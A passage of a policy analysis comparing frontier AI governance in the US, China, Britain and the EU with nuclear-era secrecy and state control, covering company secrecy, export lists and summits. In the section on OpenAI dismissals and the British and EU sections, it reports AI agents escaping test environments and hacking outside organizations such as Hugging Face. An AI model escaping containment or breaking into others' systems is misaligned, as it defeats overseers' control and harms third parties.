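| Vetting of customers | June directive, then lists of partners | By agreement since June 30 |
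| Limits on release and use | Limited launch of GPT-5.6 | By agreement |
| Control of computing power | Export and remote-access rules for chips | Binding, mainly on foreign customers |
| Staff requirements | June directive covered foreign employees | Ended on June 30 |
| Controls on research and information | Licence rule for model weights, never enforced | Unused |
| Cybersecurity requirements | Offers of government help | Voluntary |
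| Containment of deployed models | Anthropic's new filter and monitoring promises | By agreement |
| Shareholding | Talks about a 5% stake | Unused |
| Special taxes or profit rules | 25% charge on H200 sales to China | Binding, on chips only |

Only two of the thirteen levers were binding at the end of the period, and both applied to chips. The government had tried or discussed eleven, which seems to favour the forecast. However, the controls on laboratories loosened in January 2025, became very strict for 18 days in June 2026 and then gave way to cooperation, rather than tightening steadily.

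A supporter of the forecast could reasonably say that the threat of another directive gave the government most of the control it wanted. The forecast has been more accurate than the other two so far, but it runs to about 2029 and will be correct only if the informal pressure turns into lasting rules.

### The scores on markers 1 and 3

Frontier AI did not match nuclear technology on state ownership of key materials and plants (marker 1). Companies owned the leading model weights and the clusters that trained them. The US government's stake in Intel gave it little control over the company, and Intel was not a frontier laboratory. The Energy Department's supercomputers did not produce the leading models.

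A state-run development programme (marker 3) is a weak partial match. The Genesis Mission directed the government to train its own models for science, but the programme relied on private companies for chips and for the best general-purpose models, whose development the government was not directing or paying for.

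## Company secrecy in place of state classification

Because frontier laboratories remained private, their executives decided how much to publish about their research. From 2023 the leading American companies disclosed less and less, though no official had told them to. Nuclear secrecy also began voluntarily among people outside government, but the state took it over within a few years.

### The physicists' pact

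In February 1939 Leó Szilárd began asking other physicists to stop publishing on fission. Enrico Fermi's first response was "Nuts!", according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*. By early April, leading physicists in the United States and Britain had agreed to send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but to ask the editors not to print them.

Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to join the pact because they doubted that everyone would keep to it and thought a bomb was many years away. On April 22 they published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

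The physicists' second attempt at self-censorship worked better. In April 1940 a US admiral told them they could censor themselves if they wished, but the government would do nothing. That June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists, which passed the sensitive ones to a small circle of researchers. Fermi had already reluctantly agreed to hold back his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so would work well in a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon, and never obtained enough of the heavy water they tried to use instead.

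MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarizes a study of Szilárd done for the AI safety institute. It concludes that the physicists' secrecy probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that the project was so far behind for other reasons that this may have made little difference.

### From wartime compartments to the born-secret rule

Civilian scientists also introduced the wartime system of compartments, in which each person learned only what their task required. Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* that they did this to convince the armed forces that academics could keep secrets. The Army then applied the system more strictly in the Manhattan Project. The system delayed the work at least once and allegedly almost led to an accidental chain reaction at Oak Ridge, and it did not keep Soviet spies out of the project.

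Under the born-secret rule of the 1946 Act, officials usually needed only to ask for compliance. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb, and the magazine complied and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s four companies stopped their private research on uranium centrifuges at the commission's request.

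Officials rarely classified a new private invention outright. In 2001 the Energy Department classified parts of SILEX, an Australian company's laser method of enriching uranium. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) reports that the owners did not object. Secrecy News later identified at least one earlier case and probably a second, involving laser fusion work by the company KMS Fusion in the 1970s.

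The US government has taken only one private party to court for refusing to comply. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said all his information was already public, but the judge in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren 1979) found that some of the central concepts were not. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide.

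Warren based his decision on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but that could be corrected later, whereas wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war. He therefore blocked publication, in what he believed was the first order of its kind in American history. The government dropped the case after others published much the same information, so no higher court decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

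### What existing law could keep secret

No such law covers AI research. In 1946 Congress was extending secrecy that already existed, and Quist suggests that scientists accepted the peacetime rules more easily because so many had worked under the wartime ones. AI research had no similar period of secrecy. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier language models, in 2017, and students around the world were learning how it worked by the time officials became worried about AI.

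Ordinary classification covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that someone produces for it. Officials could classify research done under a defence contract, or the results of their own tests, but not a method that OpenAI developed with its own money.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to private inventions. The patent office explained in the Federal Register (2025) that it must issue a secrecy order if the head of an interested agency decides that disclosing an invention would harm national security. The inventor then cannot discuss the invention without risking fines, imprisonment and loss of the patent. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, calculates that about 6,115 orders were in effect in an average recent year, and that private inventors received only about 15 new ones annually. But the government's review under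 the act starts with a patent application, so it does not cover a training method that a laboratory keeps as a trade secret.

The deemed-export rules could stop a laboratory from sharing controlled technology with its foreign staff, as the June 2026 directive against Anthropic did for two models. But the export rules exempt technology that is already public, so they offer little protection once a researcher has posted a paper. The only standing control on model weights, issued in January 2025, never took effect.

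### What the companies withheld

In 2020 OpenAI published the size and design of GPT-3. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted both, along with the hardware, computing power, data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later.

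Google DeepMind also became more guarded about publishing its research. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that the company was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and requiring authors to convince several colleagues before publishing. One researcher said they could not imagine Google releasing the transformer paper under such rules. The company still published hundreds of papers a year, so the policy mainly affected work that competitors would find most useful.

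*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies were most secretive about training data and computing power. Part of the fall is probably due to new scoring criteria and the addition of companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose far more than most and stay in business, although IBM does not compete to build the strongest models.

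Companies also kept whole models to themselves. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release anything that capable for months. The public usually learned of such models only when a company announced a result.

Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version of its risk report. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw them when it reviewed the report in October 2026, and they led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

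### Guarding the secrets

Model weights are the most valuable thing a laboratory has to protect. The RAND Corporation's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes five levels of security, the lowest of which would stop amateurs and the highest a top-priority operation by the most capable states. According to the paper, no laboratory could yet reach the highest level, and doing so would require help from national security agencies. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it limited how fast data could leave its systems, which makes stealing a very large file slow and easier to notice. It designed these measures mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not claim that they would stop the most sophisticated state operations.

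Criminal law protects companies' secrets as well. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and computing clusters while working with companies in China. Each theft count carries up to 10 years in prison, and each espionage count up to 15. But trade-secret law punishes only people who take or misuse a secret, so an engineer who worked out Google's methods independently could publish them, unlike a physicist who independently worked out a bomb design.

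Companies also lose information through distillation, when competitors train on their models' answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to distill Claude. OpenAI had earlier hidden the raw reasoning of its o1 model from users, partly to protect its competitive position.

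### The OpenAI dismissals

Companies most often enforce secrecy by dismissing people. In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers for alleged leaking. The Information named them as Pavel Izmailov and Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner, who published the forecast of a government AI project two months later, said he had only shared a planning document with outside researchers for comment. He also said he had earlier annoyed managers by warning the board about weak security.

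A bigger dispute followed in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. A September letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI dictated the terms of the investigation and provided data on only one week of the agents' activity. Representative Casar's office released a letter complaining that OpenAI had also failed to hand over the logs he had requested.

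OpenAI then fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the first week of October. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said they had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models open to monitoring, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

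OpenAI did not disclose what the three had shared, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. OpenAI wrote the rule, investigated the breach and chose the punishment, which is troubling because the dispute partly concerned an outside check on OpenAI itself. Nuclear secrecy was not always fairer to individuals. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, lost his security clearance in 1954 after a closed hearing.

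### The two systems compared

| | Nuclear secrecy | Company secrecy about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | To stop other countries from building weapons | To stop competitors from copying products |
| Who decides | Congress defined the category; officials release items from it | Executives |
| Penalties | Up to life in prison, or death under the 1946 Act | Dismissal and lawsuits; prison for theft |
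| Independent discoverers | Bound by the rule | Free to publish |
| Leakage | The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima, with help from spies | A Chinese company published a competitive reasoning method about four months after OpenAI showed its own model |
| Outside evaluators | People with clearances | People the company invites, on its terms |
| Duration | Until officials declassify the information | Until the company or a competitor publishes |

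The example in the leakage row is DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model to reason. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many tests, with weights that anyone could download and a paper describing the training method. OpenAI's secrecy didn't prevent this, whether DeepSeek found the method independently or, as OpenAI suspected, learned something from the outputs of OpenAI's models.

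The US government often encouraged such openness. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open-weight models, and OpenAI released two the following month. DeepSeek kept its training data private, and OpenAI withheld the weights of its strongest models, but the open releases still make it hard to describe frontier AI in this period as a secret technology.

### Did company secrecy make state secrecy unnecessary?

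Company secrecy arguably took the place of state classification. In 1940 the US government could leave censorship to the physicists because they were willing to do it. If OpenAI and Google had kept publishing full details of how they built their best models, officials might have felt more pressure to classify some of the work. Secrecy probably also gave American laboratories a few months' advantage over foreign competitors that would otherwise have had the details at once.

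But AI companies did not keep their secrets from the same people as the nuclear physicists and the government had. Breit's committee shared withheld papers with other physicists who needed them, and Szilárd helped alert the president. The 1946 Act kept nuclear research from the public but required the commission to keep a committee of Congress "fully and currently informed". AI companies hid their methods from one another, and after January 2025 no general federal rule required them to report their training to the government. One congressman had to request logs of a serious security incident by letter.

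What companies withheld also suggests a commercial motive. They said least about training data and computing power, details that would help competitors and, in the case of data, copyright plaintiffs. If they had mainly wanted to keep dangerous technology from hostile states, they would have made protecting model weights from those states the priority, and RAND's assessment suggests they were far from able to do so.

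The stronger view is that company secrecy served business and left the state and the public poorly informed. State secrecy would not necessarily have worked better. Hatz describes the philosopher Toby Ord's argument, based on Soviet spying in the Manhattan Project, that the key ideas would leak even from an AI project as well guarded as Los Alamos. She also cites Zaidi and Dafoe's warning that secrecy can badly damage deliberation inside organizations and the trust that cooperation needs. Giving inspectors a legal right to see what companies withhold would address the lack of information without making the research secret.

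### The overall score on marker 2

Automatic secrecy of research (marker 2) is a weak partial match, based mainly on the classified cyber benchmark and the June 2026 directive. The companies' own secrecy doesn't count towards it, however strict, because the marker is about state control and a company that withholds a paper can also choose to publish it. The Energy Department classified SILEX, which a company had developed with its own money, but no official is publicly known to have done the same with a company's AI training method.

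## China's treatment of frontier AI and its own nuclear precedent

Several of China's best AI developers released their model weights publicly while the leading American laboratories published less. This openness contrasts with China's nuclear weapons programme, which the Communist Party ran in secret through a special ministry in the 1950s and 1960s and put ahead of almost every other national need. Because the same party still governs, that programme is a fairer benchmark for China than the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

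### How China built the bomb

In 1954 Mao Zedong asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to share nuclear weapons secrets. Khrushchev refused but offered help with civilian nuclear energy. On January 15, 1955, Mao chaired a meeting of the party's central secretariat and ordered the development of a bomb with or without Soviet assistance, according to SpaceDaily's *60 Years Since Launch of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Program*. Later that year, according to the Nuclear Museum, the Soviet Union agreed to help China with nuclear physics and let Chinese scientists come to study. In 1957 the Soviets promised China a sample bomb.

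The Soviet Union never delivered the sample bomb. In a letter dated June 20, 1959, the CPSU Central Committee told Beijing that it was withholding the sample and the technical data, citing the Geneva talks on banning nuclear tests. Chinese officials named the bomb project "596" after the year and month of the letter. The last Soviet nuclear advisers had left by August 1960. The Wilson Center's *Between Aid and Restriction* concludes that the withdrawal of Soviet aid was a significant setback but came far too late to stop China, which already had a broad nuclear industry.

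A dedicated ministry ran the nuclear programme from November 1956 and took the uninformative name "Second Ministry of Machine Building" in 1958. Its weapons designers worked at a closed site in Qinghai, on the Tibetan plateau, and a plant at Lanzhou enriched the uranium. In November 1962 the party set up a special committee under Premier Zhou Enlai, with seven vice-premiers and seven ministers, to get the programme what it needed from the rest of the government. China exploded a 22-kiloton device at Lop Nur in Xinjiang on October 16, 1964, nine years and nine months after Mao's order.

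*Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* credits the party's unwavering support, good organization and senior officials' protection of the programme from Mao's interference. It doesn't include state ownership in that explanation, and ownership does little to distinguish the nuclear programme from other Chinese industries of the period. By the end of 1956 the state had taken over nearly all private industry, so it owned the textile mills as well as the uranium plants. The ministry, the committee of top leaders, the secret sites and the first claim on scarce resources set nuclear weapons apart.

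### Private developers and registered models

China's leading AI developers began as private businesses. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Alibaba is an e-commerce company, and Moonshot is a startup funded by investors. The state had an early lead of sorts. In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed laboratory, announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. Private companies later overtook the academy, and the government did not stop them.

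China's first AI rules governed what people could see online. Carnegie Endowment (2023) identifies three main regulations, on recommendation algorithms (2021), synthetic media (2022) and generative AI (2023), with control of information as a central goal. Since August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its model before offering it to the Chinese public. By the end of 2024, regulators had registered 302 services. This partly matches marker 5, a licence before private activity, and was more binding than anything in the United States before June 2026. But the tests mostly concern forbidden content, and a laboratory doesn't need to register a model it trains for research or internal use.

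These rules also originated much lower in China's political system than the bomb did. Carnegie Endowment (2024) traces them to mid-level officials, academics, journalists and policy researchers at technology companies, who argued over drafts for years. Responsibility was still divided in April 2026, when ten agencies jointly issued rules on ethical review, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026). Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reports that the national legislature had included an AI law in its plans for 2025 and 2026 but had not published a draft.

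### Public money and military customers

In August 2025 the government issued its "AI Plus" policy, which set adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The policy covers factories, schools, hospitals and public services. It is close to the strategy that follows from Jeffrey Ding's theory, since it prioritizes spreading the technology over inventing it first.

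The state also invested in AI. It set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) in January 2025, and state-owned telephone companies built large computing centres. In October 2026, *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (Zhang, 2026) named two private companies as the main backers of DeepSeek's funding round. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* then reported that the investors included some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions. Company records also list the state-owned China Mobile and China Telecom, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). DeepSeek had not disclosed the details of the round, so it is unclear whether the state investors got any say over its research.

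The armed forces bought from the same market. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 suppliers that won at least two contracts, close to three-quarters reported no state ownership. In February 2025 Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, showed an autonomous military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's model. Norinco needed no contract with DeepSeek, because anyone can download the model's weights. A dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon could hardly arise over an open model, because the developer can't withhold weights it has already released.

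### Keeping people and companies at home

Some measures look much more strategic. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. China's nuclear bomb designers lived under far stricter rules. Deng Jiaxian, one of the most important, disappeared from public life in 1958, and the public did not learn about his work until 1986. By contrast, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, appeared on television at a meeting with Xi Jinping in February 2025.

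China used state power most clearly against a company that had already left the country. The startup behind Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the web, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In summer 2025 it laid off staff in China and became a Singapore company, and that December Meta bought it for more than $2 billion. China's planning agency ordered Meta to unwind the purchase. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) interprets the order as an effort to stop American companies from acquiring Chinese talent and intellectual property. By August 2026 Manus was becoming independent again and deleting some users' data from its months under Meta, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Manus had built its product largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's, so the company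 Beijing was protecting was well short of a frontier laboratory.

Officials also pressed companies to buy fewer Nvidia chips, and in July 2025 they summoned Nvidia to answer questions about alleged backdoors in the H20. The effort to replace foreign chips led to the project that most resembles the bomb programme. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype of the most advanced type of lithography machine in a guarded Shenzhen laboratory. Some of them worked under false names, and a party commission led by a vice-premier oversaw the wider effort. The machine had not yet made a working chip. China thus used the methods of its bomb programme to develop equipment it could not buy, and left AI models to companies.

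### The export list of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those the country bans from export or lets companies export only with a licence. Of the 40, 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine (Global Times, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) covers most of the AI rules, and *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (EconoTimes, 2026) covers those on hacking tools.

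| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Large models trained on "core data", the most sensitive legal category | Ban |
| Agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Ban |
| Technology for generating malicious code | Ban |
| Large models trained on "important data" | Licence |
| Agents above a set level of performance | Licence |
| Technology for discovering software vulnerabilities | Licence |
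| Designs for stacked AI chips | Licence |
| Use of a model through an app, website or programming interface | Exempt |
| Technology already public through open source or academic papers | Exempt |

The draft also sets thresholds for large models: more than 10^26 operations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability in the global top ten. Biden's 2023 reporting rule also used the 10^26 figure. The top-ten test has an advantage over a fixed number because it rises automatically as models improve, but someone has to decide which ranking to use.

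A new model is not public until its developer releases it, so the exemption for open source may not cover the first release, and the ministry may still have to consider it. Exporters of the listed technologies already had to register while the rules were in draft. On October 22 an account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". Officials therefore seem to have gained a chance to stop a model before its release. They made little use of it at first, since both companies were cleared within six days. EconoTimes also reports that another developer, Z.ai, published the weights of its GLM-5.3 model online while the draft was still open for comment.

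*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that Beijing wants oversight when a company hands over a model or installs it on foreign servers, but not when foreigners use it online. Lutnick's June directive, by contrast, restricted online use.

The commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it was not directed at any particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). This is only partly convincing, since AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry was concerned about systems that write and modify malicious software on their own, and that Claude Mythos had worried Beijing. In July officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.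 Trivium China, a research firm, said the officials were trying to balance the models' competitiveness against security risks. The October draft suggests that they gave more weight to competitiveness, because Chinese models were gaining foreign users on price and a ban on online access would have ended that.

### What Trump and Xi put in writing

The two governments discussed AI at summits in Washington in September 2026 and Shenzhen in November. Some accounts of what they agreed are more official than others.

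| Meeting | Reported agreement | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Humans keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | Written accounts from both governments |
| Trump and Xi, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | US government announcement |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | AI should stay "always under human control" | China's account of the talks |
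| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | Some "joint guardrails" are needed | Remarks by Trump, without details |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | Humans always take part in military decisions made with AI | A television interview with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, Trump and Xi also agreed in September to call AI "super intelligence". At the same summit, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted them (The Business Times' *'Under human control'*, 2026). They disagreed again in speeches in November, when Trump rejected global regulation and Xi asked for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

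Bessent's claim would be the most important of these if it held. He made it on CNBC on November 20, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how it would work. Such an agreement would also be very hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but an officer who studies a target for an hour leaves much the same record as one who approves a machine's suggestion in two seconds.

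The AI incident channel is the closest parallel to early nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline by memorandum in June 1963, and two months later they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They did not inspect each other's missile bases until the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. By that standard, an AI channel without a treaty is an ordinary first step.

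Treating AI as China treated nuclear weapons would require even less restraint. China denounced the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty as a way for the nuclear powers to keep their monopoly, tested its first bomb the next year, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992. It has never accepted a treaty limit on its number of warheads. In 2026, however, Xi Jinping asked for common rules on AI while China was behind in the technology. Xi may sincerely worry about AI, but limits on frontier AI would also hold back the leading country more than China.

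### Does the party need to own the laboratories?

One view is that Beijing has no reason to nationalize companies it already controls. A 2017 law requires organizations and citizens to assist state intelligence work. In 2020, after Jack Ma criticized regulators, they halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, the Alibaba financial affiliate he founded, days before trading was due to begin. State bodies hold 1% stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, and the ByteDance stake came with a board seat. The Manus order also fits this view, because Beijing still had power over the company after its founders moved to Singapore.

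The other view is that Beijing treats AI mainly as an economic technology, and uses its power over AI companies much as it does over other important businesses. The AI Plus targets support this view, as does the export draft, which listed large models alongside solar cells and gene therapies.

Party control is a good explanation for the lack of nationalization, but it doesn't explain what the government allowed the companies to do. The party had stopped Ant's listing and could also have stopped DeepSeek from publishing its weights, or from describing in *Nature* in September 2025 how it had trained R1, but it allowed both. In 1956 the party had more control over the economy than it has now and still created a special ministry for the bomb, so leaders evidently didn't think control alone was enough when they saw a technology as a matter of survival.

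The economic view therefore fits the period up to 2025 better. In 2026 the Manus order and the export draft moved policy towards treating the best AI as a national asset, which is still far from treating it as a weapon. The two views would predict different decisions if a Chinese company built a model with hacking abilities like those of Mythos and wanted to publish the weights. If officials refused, it would show that they were willing to give up foreign users for security.

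### What outsiders cannot see

This account rests on public rules, press reports and the models that companies chose to release. Outsiders cannot tell whether the military trains large models, what officials tell company executives in private, or what conditions came with the state's investment in DeepSeek. A secret laboratory with a few thousand chips would be easy to hide, though rivals would probably notice if the country's best researchers stopped publishing.

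The nuclear case is a reason for caution about such inferences. American officials watched China's bomb programme from spy planes and satellites, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk publicly predicted the test more than two weeks in advance. But the declassified documents in Burr (2014), *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, show that its progress surprised American analysts. They had expected a plutonium bomb, but the fallout showed that China had used enriched uranium.

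### The scores on markers 1 to 3, 6 and 8

| Marker | China's bomb programme by 1964 | Frontier AI in China by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State ownership | Full | Partial: state companies own some computing and hold shares in developers, but private companies own the leading models |
| 2. Automatic secrecy | Full in practice | Weak partial: reported travel limits and possible checks before release, alongside open weights and published methods |
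| 3. State-run programme | Full | Partial: state laboratories build models, but private ones lead |
| 6. Supplier controls abroad | None | Partial: one country acting alone, with a draft list and wide exemptions |
| 8. Treaty with inspection | None | None: summits, a dialogue and an incident channel |

China comes somewhat closer than the United States to treating frontier AI like nuclear technology, both in state ownership and in having a state programme. Part of that difference has little to do with AI, because the Chinese state owns telephone companies and takes stakes in promising businesses of all kinds. The open release of model weights puts China further from the secrecy of its own nuclear programme than any American laboratory was from that of the Manhattan Project.

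## The United Kingdom, the European Union and other US allies

Britain, like China, built a nuclear bomb after a partner stopped helping. British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project under an agreement that Winston Churchill and Roosevelt signed at Quebec in 1943, and British ministers expected to share the results in peacetime. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended that cooperation. If AI had followed the same course, the United States would have shut its allies out for years, and the larger allies would have started their own state programmes.

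### What Britain and France did after 1946

In January 1947, five months after Truman signed the Act, Prime Minister Clement Attlee and five other ministers secretly decided to build a British bomb. Parliament had already passed a British Atomic Energy Act, which let ministers demand information, inspect premises and license production. Attlee's government spent nearly £100 million on the project, roughly £3 billion in today's money, without telling Parliament how much.

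Britain had other reasons to build its own bomb besides the American law. The government had announced a nuclear research centre at Harwell in October 1945, ten months before the Act, and several ministers wanted a bomb for the influence it would bring. Britain tested one in October 1952 and a successful hydrogen bomb design in November 1957. In July 1958 Congress allowed the United States to share weapon designs with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on their own, a condition written with Britain in mind, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement. Britain regained full access 12 years after losing it, largely because it had shown it could develop weapons without American help.

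France founded its atomic energy commission, the CEA, in 1945 and tested a bomb in 1960 without comparable American help. Canada also lost access in 1946 but never built a bomb, so exclusion by the United States did not always lead to a national weapons programme.

### Britain's institute without powers

Britain's main response to frontier AI was to set up a testing body, the AI Safety Institute. It grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak announced the institute that November at a summit at Bletchley Park.

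The UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the institute's work had centred on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and never on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year (about $88 million) and more than 100 technical staff. Its funding is almost nine times the $10 million that Congress set aside for its American counterpart, CAISI, for fiscal 2026.

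The institute gets models before release because companies agree to provide them. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos for safety testing. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended voluntary access in evidence printed in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He said that, as far as he knew, no country outside the United States had used the law to get access to unreleased models. He said Britain had got access by employing people whose tests the companies found useful, and he did not want to risk losing it by changing the method.

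Charlie Maynard, an opposition MP, replied that the institute had produced only interim results on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because its testing period was so short. Narayan disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate the models, but agreed with Maynard that Britain could not stop their release. He added that Britain couldn't stop Chinese models either, and that it had to prepare for resilience "rather than total containment". Narayanan and Kapoor recommended a similar approach, which is nearly the opposite of nuclear policy.

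Narayan's argument holds as long as the companies want the institute's help, but it is much weaker if a company has something to hide. Britain was also still exposed to decisions by the US government. The June 2026 directive covered every foreigner, which by its terms included the British government's testers.

Ministers had been relaxed about legislation. In April 2026 Narayan said in a written answer, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use". The government became more willing to legislate after AI agents broke out of several tests that summer. In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would consider using a cybersecurity bill to get serious AI incidents and near misses reported, and Narayan said the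 government would "legislate wherever necessary".

A month later, MPs concluded that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps, including no legal right to test models and no power to halt their deployment. Britain had given ministers comparable powers over atomic energy 15 months after Hiroshima.

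### The AI Act and its first test

The EU chose a binding law, but modelled it on product regulation. The AI Act of 2024 applies when a company places a model or system on the European market, wherever the company is based. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's reporting order. The smallest computing cluster covered by Biden's order would pass the European threshold in about 28 hours at full speed.

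The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the threshold, though it can argue that the model is not risky. It then has to test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer does not need permission to train or release the model. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand access to a model for evaluation, restrict or recall one that breaks the rules, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In May 2026, Anthropic's revenue was approaching a rate of $47 billion a year, 3% of which would be about $1.4 billion.

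The EU AI Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. By contrast, the US Atomic Energy Act was intended mainly to control a weapon and left civilian uses for later.

The first test of these powers concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked outside organizations during testing. The Commission sent both companies questions in October. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations could open that month. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the decision might slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

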